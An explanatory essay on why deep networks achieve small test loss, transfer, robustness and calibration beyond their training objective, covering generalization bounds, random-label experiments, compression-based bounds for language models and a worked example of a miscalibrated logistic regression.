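# Why deep networks do more than their training objective asks: test loss, transfer, robustness and calibration

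## What the training objective asks for and what trained networks also do

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from examples by adjusting the weights of a neural network. The network consists of many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and the weights are numbers used in those steps. A network can have from a few thousand to many billions of them. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use such networks. Training lowers a single quantity, the training objective, which is usually the network's average error on the training examples.

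Networks trained this way often also do nearly as well on new examples as on the ones they trained on. Their inner layers often hold information useful for tasks they weren't trained on. A network trained on photographs may keep some of its accuracy on sketches, and some networks' confidence scores match how often their predictions are correct. None of these properties is guaranteed, and theorists still disagree about which follow from the objective and which come from the data, the network's design or the training algorithm.

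### How a network learns

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, an objective, and a learning rule with its starting weights. Researchers can inspect all four, including every weight at every training step. The obstacle to a theory is the complexity of their interaction.

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and toads. The training set consists of $n$ photographs $x_i$, each with its correct label $y_i$. For each photograph the last layer computes one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

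$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}$$

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A network that puts 0.9 on the right answer incurs a loss of 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The training objective is the average over the training set, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights:

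$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Gradient descent lowers this average. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight increases. The algorithm moves every weight a small step the other way and repeats:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, and the algorithm is called stochastic gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and image classifiers commonly train for many epochs.

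A language model trains in the same way on a much larger classification task. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. The input is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the token that comes next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining as lowering the cross-entropy on this prediction task. For a training text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the quantity to lower is

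$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the targets come from the text itself. In nanoGPT, a small open implementation that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes, the targets are the input text shifted by one position, and the program computes the loss at all positions in parallel. Pretraining produces a base model. Companies then apply post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning), which has its own objectives. The pretraining formula contains no term for grammar, arithmetic or the capital of France. A base model learns these only to the extent that they help it predict the next token, or as a by-product of learning to predict it.

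### Small test loss

A program can reach zero training loss by storing every training photograph with its label in a table, but it would be useless on a new photograph. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick the field depends on. Model builders may do as they like with the training set, and researchers use the test set to rank the resulting models. The test loss is the average loss on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, which a finite test set can only estimate. Hardt also summarizes the argument of benchmark critics that this estimate becomes less reliable as researchers fit their models to the quirks of the test set.

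Training minimizes average loss on the training data, but the user cares about average loss on new data (Isola, 2024, *Lecture 6* of MIT's deep learning course). The term "generalization error" can obscure this difference because, as Hsu (2020) found in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, it is used both for the test error and for the gap between test and training error. Suppose one network has 0% training error and 8% test error, while another has 20% and 21%. Anyone would prefer the first network for its lower test error, even though its gap is 8 percentage points and the second's is only 1.

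Of these properties, small test loss is the closest to the training objective, because it applies the same formula to different examples. If the weights were chosen without using the training examples, the training loss would be an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Gradient descent biases the estimate because it uses those examples to choose the weights.

How far the training loss departs from the test loss depends on how often the network sees each example. The Pythia research language models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) puts at just under one pass over their text collection, or about one and a half passes over the version without duplicates. In a single pass, nearly every batch is new to the network, so the loss on that batch, measured before the weights change, is close to a test loss. Text collections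 have since grown, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes models pretrained on 4, 9 and 36 trillion tokens. The model trained on up to 9 trillion tokens has 1.23 billion weights, which is up to about 7,000 tokens per weight. At that scale, lowering the training loss effectively lowers the test loss, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) notes.

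Some image classifiers instead train on the same few thousand photographs a hundred times. This may have more in common with training on fresh samples than one would expect. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set with networks trained only on fresh samples, and concluded that how fast a network learns from fresh samples largely determines how well it generalizes from a fixed set.

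### Representations and transfer

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which together form the layer's representation of the input. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produces 2,048 activations. To find out what information a representation contains, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations alone. For example, they might train a probe on a network that classifies animal species to predict whether a photograph was taken indoors. If the probe does well on held-out photographs, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe on a network with random weights is a useful baseline, since some information about the input survives almost any processing.

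The loss depends on the weights only through the output probabilities, so two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, whatever their hidden layers compute. However, because the final layer is linear, a low training loss requires the last hidden layer to arrange the training classes so that a linear classifier can separate them. The objective implies nothing about any other set of labels.

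Engineers use transfer when they fine-tune a pretrained network. For example, they take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replace the final layer, which outputs 1,000 class scores, with one for the new task, and continue gradient descent on the new data. Transfer is measured by comparing the result with that of a network with the same architecture trained on the same new data from random weights. If the pretrained network reaches 85% accuracy and the other reaches 60%, pretraining added 25 percentage points. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) lists two benefits of transfer, easier optimization and better generalization, but reports that it is still unclear why and how transferred representations produce them.

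In transfer learning, the first training objective does not include the second task, which may not exist yet when the first run ends. Fine-tuning has its own loss, and the earlier run only provides the starting point for gradient descent. An account of transfer therefore has to explain why some starting points are better than others for tasks that played no part in producing them, and the value of the original loss is not enough to explain this.

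### Accuracy under distribution shift

A test set in the strict sense comes from the same distribution as the training data, but users' data rarely does. To measure what happens when the data change, researchers run a trained network on data from a different distribution, with no further training. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) used five such sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected by a method similar to the original), ImageNet-A (photographs selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and similar damage).

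Some studies report accuracy on the shifted data, and others report the drop in accuracy from the ordinary test set. These measures can rank networks differently. A network that falls from 90% on the ordinary test set to 60% on sketches loses more accuracy than one that falls from 70% to 55%, but it still classifies sketches more accurately.

The objective averages over the training distribution. If that distribution produces no sketches, sketches contribute nothing to the training or test loss, and even a network with the lowest possible test loss could behave in any way on them. The choice of loss can still affect behavior on such images. When *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* replaced softmax cross-entropy with various alternatives in ResNet-50, accuracy on the shifted sets rose in almost all cases, while the effects on calibration were mixed. None of those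 losses included shifted images, so they could only have had these effects by changing the solution that training reached.

### Calibration

A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses this example to introduce the notion. For a classifier, the confidence is the probability it puts on its top answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

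$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this directly with a finite number of answers, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. The standard remedy is to sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin $B_m$, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

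$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right and 26 of the 40.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

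The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one. If we put all 100 answers into a single bin, the two errors partly cancel. Average confidence is then 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE halves to 0.04 even though the answers haven't changed.

This sensitivity to the bins is ECE's best-known weakness. Pavlovic adds that modern networks tend to give high confidences, so a few top bins carry nearly all the weight, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. ECE also ignores every probability but the largest. A self-driving car that is 70% sure the road is empty should perhaps act differently when the other 30% is on "person" than when it is on "animal". Stricter definitions require the whole list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. For example, among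 inputs for which the network outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the three classes should occur in those proportions.

A poor classifier can have a low ECE. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a program that always outputs "cat, 70%" has an ECE of zero, even though its output doesn't depend on the picture. For this reason, some researchers also report the cross-entropy or the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities).

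Calibration is more closely tied to the training objective than transfer or accuracy under shift is. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. If an event has probability 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The predictor with the lowest expected loss, out of all possible predictors, therefore outputs the true probabilities and is calibrated.

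Real training falls short of this ideal, as Błasiok and colleagues explain, because gradient descent searches only the functions that one architecture can compute, stops at an approximate minimum, and usually works from a finite sample. A predictor that is reasonably accurate but still some way from the truth need not be calibrated. Networks trained on cross-entropy have been well calibrated in some periods and badly calibrated in others, so the choice of a proper loss cannot fully explain calibration.

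### From Barak's puzzles to two questions

People were asking why large networks generalize long before the networks worked well. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters do not overfit, meaning fit the accidents of their training data at the expense of new data. Simon and colleagues describe how learning theorists first studied what functions a network can express, then when learning from a finite sample generalizes, and later the structured representations and regularities found in trained networks.

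Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, collected the open problems in a blog post, *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019). His generalization puzzle starts from a classical counting argument. If a training procedure chooses among fewer than $2^k$ classifiers, and $k$ is smaller than $\epsilon^2 n$, then with high probability the chosen classifier's test error is within about $\epsilon$ of its training error. The number of classifiers grows roughly exponentially with the number of parameters, so the argument applies only when there are more examples than parameters. It doesn't cover image classifiers with millions of parameters and tens of thousands of examples, and such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

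Barak then shows that a low training loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low test loss. Take a network large enough to fit $20n$ arbitrary labels. Some setting of its weights gets all $n$ training examples right and $19n$ others wrong. In effect, this network has learned from data with 95% of the labels wrong, and it does worse than a coin toss on new examples. Another setting gets every training example wrong and the $19n$ others right, and it performs nearly as well as a network trained on clean data. Test loss thus depends heavily on which of the many minima the algorithm reaches, and Barak observes that many tricks for faster optimization lead to worse minima.

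The off-distribution puzzle is why networks work at all on data unlike their training data. For example, a network trained on ImageNet photographs often still recognizes a dog in an image from a self-driving car's camera. Classifiers did markedly worse on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set than on the original, but those that did better on the original also did better on the new one.

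Robustness poses the opposite puzzle, because networks are surprisingly bad at it. An alteration too small for a person to notice can change the network's answer to a picture, and researchers have printed a plastic turtle that most systems of the time classified as a rifle. One remedy is to train the network to minimize its worst loss over all small alterations of each picture. The resulting networks were more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Barak reports an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, which is that fine detail people ignore may still predict the label. If cat owners bought better cameras than dog owners, lens quality would help to tell cats from dogs, and a network trained to ignore such detail would be less accurate.

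The natural distributions puzzle, which Barak credits to Ilya Sutskever, concerns the data. Networks readily learn images and text but struggle with some very simple rules, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so something about natural data must suit them. The list also includes how to interpret a network's internals and why gradient descent finds a minimum at all.

In 2019 these were separate puzzles. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (2022), Barak proposed a picture that would connect several of them. He contrasts two processes. In the first, a statistician fits a model by picking a family of functions and minimizing a loss, perhaps with a penalty for complexity, and hopes for a low error on the wider population. She expects intermediate complexity to work best. She also expects that mixing data from two sources will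 make her task harder, that halving the error will take about four times the data, and that a different loss or dataset will give a different model.

The other process is teaching a student to compute derivatives. What she learns helps her solve related problems, even when the old answers don't apply. Extra algebra exercises don't make her worse at calculus. At some point she suddenly understands a concept. Students with different textbooks end up with much the same understanding, and the same exercises are harder for all of them.

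Barak claims that the code of deep learning matches the statistician, but that the networks behave like the student. He argues mainly from self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabelled data, for instance by filling in a hidden part of an image, and a linear probe then predicts labels from the network's representation. The same representation serves many tasks. More varied data helps, and within reason the choice of loss makes little difference. On this view, the training objective is a set of exercises, and we should expect what the network learns from them to transfer to other tasks.

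The picture is an attractive metaphor, but Barak concedes that he has no formal definition of a skill. Some of his evidence was also thin, since he supported the claim of sudden gains in ability with plots of PaLM, a Google language model, at only three sizes. The picture also fits poorly with the robustness puzzle, because a network can mistake a turtle for a rifle when the pattern on its shell is changed, while a child who has learned what a turtle is would not.

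This history raises the questions of whether one cause produces all the properties and whether a network can have one of them without the others. Opinions on a common cause differed in the comments under the 2019 post, where a reader hoped for a unified theory of supervised learning, while Barak came to suspect that no full theory exists. The program that always outputs "cat, 70%" has perfect calibration and none of the other properties, but it is not useful, so competent networks are the more interesting cases. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, a position paper, argues that language models with equivalent test loss can behave in markedly different ways. If that holds widely, whatever produces a small test loss cannot alone explain everything else that trained networks do.

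## Theory of small test loss

### The finite-class bound

Barak's counting argument takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose someone picks one classifier $h$ before looking at any training data. Call its error rate on new examples $R(h)$ and its error rate on $n$ independent training examples $\hat R(h)$. Each training example is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(h)$, so the two rates should be close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a gap of $t$ or more:

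$$P\bigl(R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge t\bigr) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Training picks its classifier after looking at the data, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. The usual way round this is to guard against a large gap in every classifier that training might have picked. If these form a finite class $H$, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

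$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Theorists call a guarantee that covers the whole class at once uniform convergence.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $n = 50{,}000$ training images. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters has $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 222 million. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 47. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Such bounds are called "vacuous".

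The proof divides the failure probability equally among the classifiers, but it doesn't have to. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the weighted version. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\delta$. The total is still at most $\delta$, and the bound becomes

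$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If all the weights $P(h)$ are equal, the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. $P$ is called a prior, but it need not represent anyone's belief about the data, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. One useful choice is $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. $K(h)$ is not computable, but it is at most the size of a compressed file containing the network, plus a small overhead.

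With 50,000 examples, a solution describable in 1,000 bits has $\ln(1/P(h)) = 693$ and a bound of about 0.08, even if the network has ten million parameters. The bound depends on the length of the description of the parameter setting that training reached. It drops below 1 once that description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can spread over all of them, and the divergence is smaller than if $Q$ specified one setting exactly.

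### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that refuted several older explanations of small test loss. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image classifiers without changing the training settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing.

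| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Training networks on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, an Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without retuning. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, training error still fell to zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were using the remaining signal and memorizing the random labels.

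The two runs of each network had the same architecture, number of weights, optimizer and images, and differed only in the labels. Yet the small Inception network's generalization gap rose from about 14 percentage points to 90. A quantity that is the same in both runs can't explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) and Rademacher complexity (how well the best member of a class fits random labels, on average), which is close to its maximum for networks like these. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the learned classifier's loss, is ruled out too, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

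The runs in the table used no explicit regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting). Adding random crops of the training images raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, but the network generalized fairly well without them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the reply that gradient descent can reach only a small part of what the architecture can express fails. If the reachable class were simple, networks trained on random labels would have had a high training error, but their training error was low.

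### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

Uniform convergence might still explain small test loss if $H$ included only the networks that training reaches on ordinary data, and not the bad ones it can reach on random labels. Many theorists tried to restrict $H$ this way after 2016, usually by limiting the size of the weights or their distance from their initial values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first found that the resulting bounds can get worse with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the number of training examples $m$ grew, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. The bounds contain weight norms, which grew with the data. The bounds behaved better with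 larger batches, but their growth here shows that they miss something about generalization.

They then proved that the trouble can lie in uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first equals $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/m$. The second is pure Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with $D$ much larger than $m$ and a typical squared length of 32. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step per example produces

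$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, x_2^{(i)}$$

On a new input, the first part adds $4$ toward the correct label. The second adds almost nothing, because in so many dimensions fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the stored noise. The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new inputs. On a training input, the stored noise matches the input's own noise, so the second part adds about $32$, for a total near $36$.

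Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with the sign of the noise reversed in every example and the labels unchanged. On $S'$, the classifier's output in the correct direction is about $4 - 32 = -28$, so it gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as probable a training set as $S$.

Uniform convergence lets us ignore a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, but we must ignore the same sets for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most $1/4$, both $S$ and its reversal $S'$ remain for at least half of all draws. The classifier learned from $S$ has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on $S'$, so any bound that covers both sets must be close to 1. This is true even when $H$ contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a tiny test error. Making $H$ any smaller would leave out classifiers that training might return.

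Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,000 and 65,000 points. Test error fell as the data grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has many tiny distortions near the training points. New examples almost never land in these distortions.

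Nagarajan and Kolter don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization. Their proof applies to two-sided bounds on the gap, but they argue that existing PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one-sided form, also fail in their examples. Their result doesn't contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about whether a learning problem is solvable in general, while the puzzle here is about one algorithm on one distribution.

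### Wilson's case for soft inductive biases

Wilson argues that none of this required new theory, because the weighted bound already covers the phenomena that people find surprising. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, which keeps every solution available but favors some of those that fit equally well. A hard bias instead removes solutions from the class, as when an engineer allows only straight lines.

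His running example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of $x$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j 2^j w_j^2$$

When the polynomial is fitted to points from a smooth curve, it relies on the low powers and predicts new points reasonably well. When it is fitted to pure noise, it uses the high powers and passes through every point. The same model can therefore memorize noise and still generalize on structured data, which is called benign overfitting. Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method, reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

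The description-length bound also distinguishes the random labels in that experiment from the true ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all of them, given the images, needs a description at least about that long, which puts the bound above 1. A much shorter description may suffice for true labels. Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% probability. This is well above the best measured error rates but still informative.

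Overparametrization (having more weights than training examples) stops being a paradox on this view, because the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. Wilson cites evidence that larger trained networks often compress to smaller files than smaller ones do. He explains double descent in the same way. In double descent, test loss falls as a network grows, rises as it approaches the size at which it can just fit all the training data, then falls again. Before that size, extra weights help the network fit accidents of the data. Beyond it, many settings fit perfectly, and the flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, take up a growing share of the space. One measure of flatness is the effective dimensionality

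$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. It roughly counts the directions that the data pin down. In both a linear model and a ResNet-18 image classifier, it rose until the model could fit the data and then fell along with the test loss.

Wilson's case and the counterexample are compatible. In the linear example, the stored noise $w_2$ takes many bits to describe, and the weighted bound is nearly vacuous for any prior. Deleting $w_2$ leaves a classifier with a good bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that successful bounds for deep networks apply to modified networks in which compression has removed something like $w_2$. Wilson answers that the compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the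 originals, and that newer bounds need much milder compression.

### Bounds for language models

Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because tokens aren't independent and cross-entropy has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the dependence by treating whole documents or long sequences as the examples. It capped the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary into the model's predictions.

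SubLoRA compresses the change in the weights from their random starting values. It writes this change as a product of two thin matrices and confines those matrices to a small random subspace. The starting values add almost nothing to the compressed size, since a random seed regenerates them. For a GPT-2 model, the sequence-level bound was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing, and the bound on the error rate for the next token was 96.17%. These bounds prove that the model has learned at least a little. The sequence-level bound assumes that sequences are drawn at random from one fixed collection of text, so it covers other sequences in that collection but not newly written text.

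Compression this severe damages the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) describes the earlier bounds as applying to models that write poor text. It treats individual tokens as the data points, using martingales to allow each token to depend on the ones before it. Because there are many more tokens than documents, the compressed model's description can be longer while the bound stays non-vacuous. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which is in practical use. Its compression methods include post-training quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

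Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, went further with the Pythia models. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bits stored per weight, the complexity per token is approximately

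$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2$$

Their bound on the gap, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, is

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss added by quantization}$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token and $\sqrt{2C}$ pays for the cap on the loss. The paper works an example with $V = 50{,}000$ and $b = 3$, which gives $C \approx 1/9$ and a gap of at most about $1.22 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.10 \approx 1.8$ nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, while uniform guessing costs about 11. In the experiments themselves, the authors quantized ordinary trained Pythia models to 4 bits per weight, and the bound improved with model size. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, failed to quantize properly, and they left it out.

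This bound is much tighter than the one for GPT-2, but it covers only fresh draws of each next token in the contexts of the training text. Good prediction in those contexts makes good prediction in new documents plausible, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two is not yet understood.

Work in 2026 has tried other ways of measuring complexity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal activations, instead of counting weights. Its bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, where guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. The GPT-2 result is fragile, since reducing the calibration set from 200,000 to 32,000 raises the bound to 20.11 bits and makes it vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with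 Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search for non-vacuous bounds to post-training.

### Why training finds compressible networks

A compression bound is a poor substitute for a test set when the goal is to guarantee a network's accuracy. For one fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 held-out examples limit the gap between test-set error and true error to 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A compression bound is therefore useful only for what it explains. It shows that a network which fits the data and has a short description will do well on new data, but critics fairly object that it doesn't explain why training finds such a network.

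The complaint applies most strongly to SubLoRA, which trains the model in compressed form from the start. Its results show that compressible solutions exist and that a restricted search can find them. Quantizing an ordinary Pythia model after training gives better evidence about ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information training puts into the weights by adding up how far the loss at each step exceeded the final loss. The estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the model's size, so information per token falls as models grow. They concede that this shows the complexity is low but doesn't explain why, because the calculation takes the shape of the training curve as given.

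Wilson's partial answer is that if good solutions occupy far more of the weight space than bad ones, almost any method that reaches a low training loss will find a good one. He cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large residual networks nearly as well with full-batch gradient descent as with stochastic gradient descent, and Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got competitive test results. These results make it less likely that randomness in gradient descent produces small test loss. If he is right, Barak's bad minima exist but are rare. His answer doesn't explain why good solutions occupy so much of the space, and he calls the stronger compression bias of larger models an open question.

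Another objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that simplicity depends on the description language. A network with a short description in one language may have a long one in another, and the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Wilson replies that changing the programming language adds at most the length of a translating program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. That seems right for a language model, but it is wrong for CIFAR-10, where adding one kilobyte to the 1,000-bit description raises the bound from 0.08 to 0.25.

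Sterkenburg and colleagues write that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of individual models to generalization, though they discuss these bounds in a footnote. I think this understates the weighted bound, which holds for any data distribution. They are right about the explanation as a whole, because it also depends on the data having patterns that short networks can fit, as photographs and English text do and random labels do not.

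### One loss on one distribution

Every result here concerns the average of one loss over one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality compares the training average with the average over the distribution that produced the training examples, so even a tight bound for photographs does not limit the error rate for sketches. Wilson mentions non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on one problem and then transferred to another, even with a different kind of data, but these bounds also concern the average loss on the new problem's distribution.

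A network with a bad test loss can still be useful for other tasks. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) pretrained image classifiers on random labels, which leaves them no better than chance on their own test set, and then fine-tuned them on fresh CIFAR-10 images. The pretraining helped on the new task under some settings, but under others it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

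## Theory of calibration

### A miscalibrated logistic regression

The best of all possible predictors under a proper loss is calibrated, but Błasiok and colleagues use a small example to show that the best predictor a given model can express may be badly calibrated. Many practitioners believe that minimizing a proper loss is enough to produce calibrated predictions. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, gives this as the reason why its logistic regression is well calibrated by default.

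In the example, the input is a single number $x$ and the label $y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $y = 0$, $x$ is uniform on $[-3, 1]$, and when $y = 1$, it is uniform on $[-1, 3]$. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below $-1$, one half between $-1$ and $1$, and 1 above $1$. Half of all inputs fall in the middle region. Logistic regression fits a curve of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx+b)}}$$

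The expected cross-entropy is lowest at $b = 0$ and $w \approx 1.45$. With these values, the predicted probability of label 1 rises from 0.19 at $x = -1$ to 0.81 at $x = 1$, although the true frequency of label 1 is 50% throughout that interval. When the prediction is 0.75, for example, the label is 1 only half the time.

This curve minimizes the loss over the whole distribution, so its miscalibration is not due to a shortage of data or a weak optimizer. Setting $w = b = 0$ gives a perfectly calibrated member of the same family, because the prediction is then always 0.5 and the label is 1 half the time. But the cross-entropy of that constant prediction is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted curve, so minimizing the loss selects the miscalibrated curve over the calibrated one.

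### Relabelling the outputs

The fitted curve would improve if every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 were replaced with 0.5, every higher one with 1 and every lower one with 0. The new predictions would be calibrated, with a cross-entropy of 0.347. A function $\kappa$ that changes predictions in this way, based only on the prediction and not on $x$, is called a post-processing function. Logistic regression can't make this change because its formula produces only S-shaped curves.

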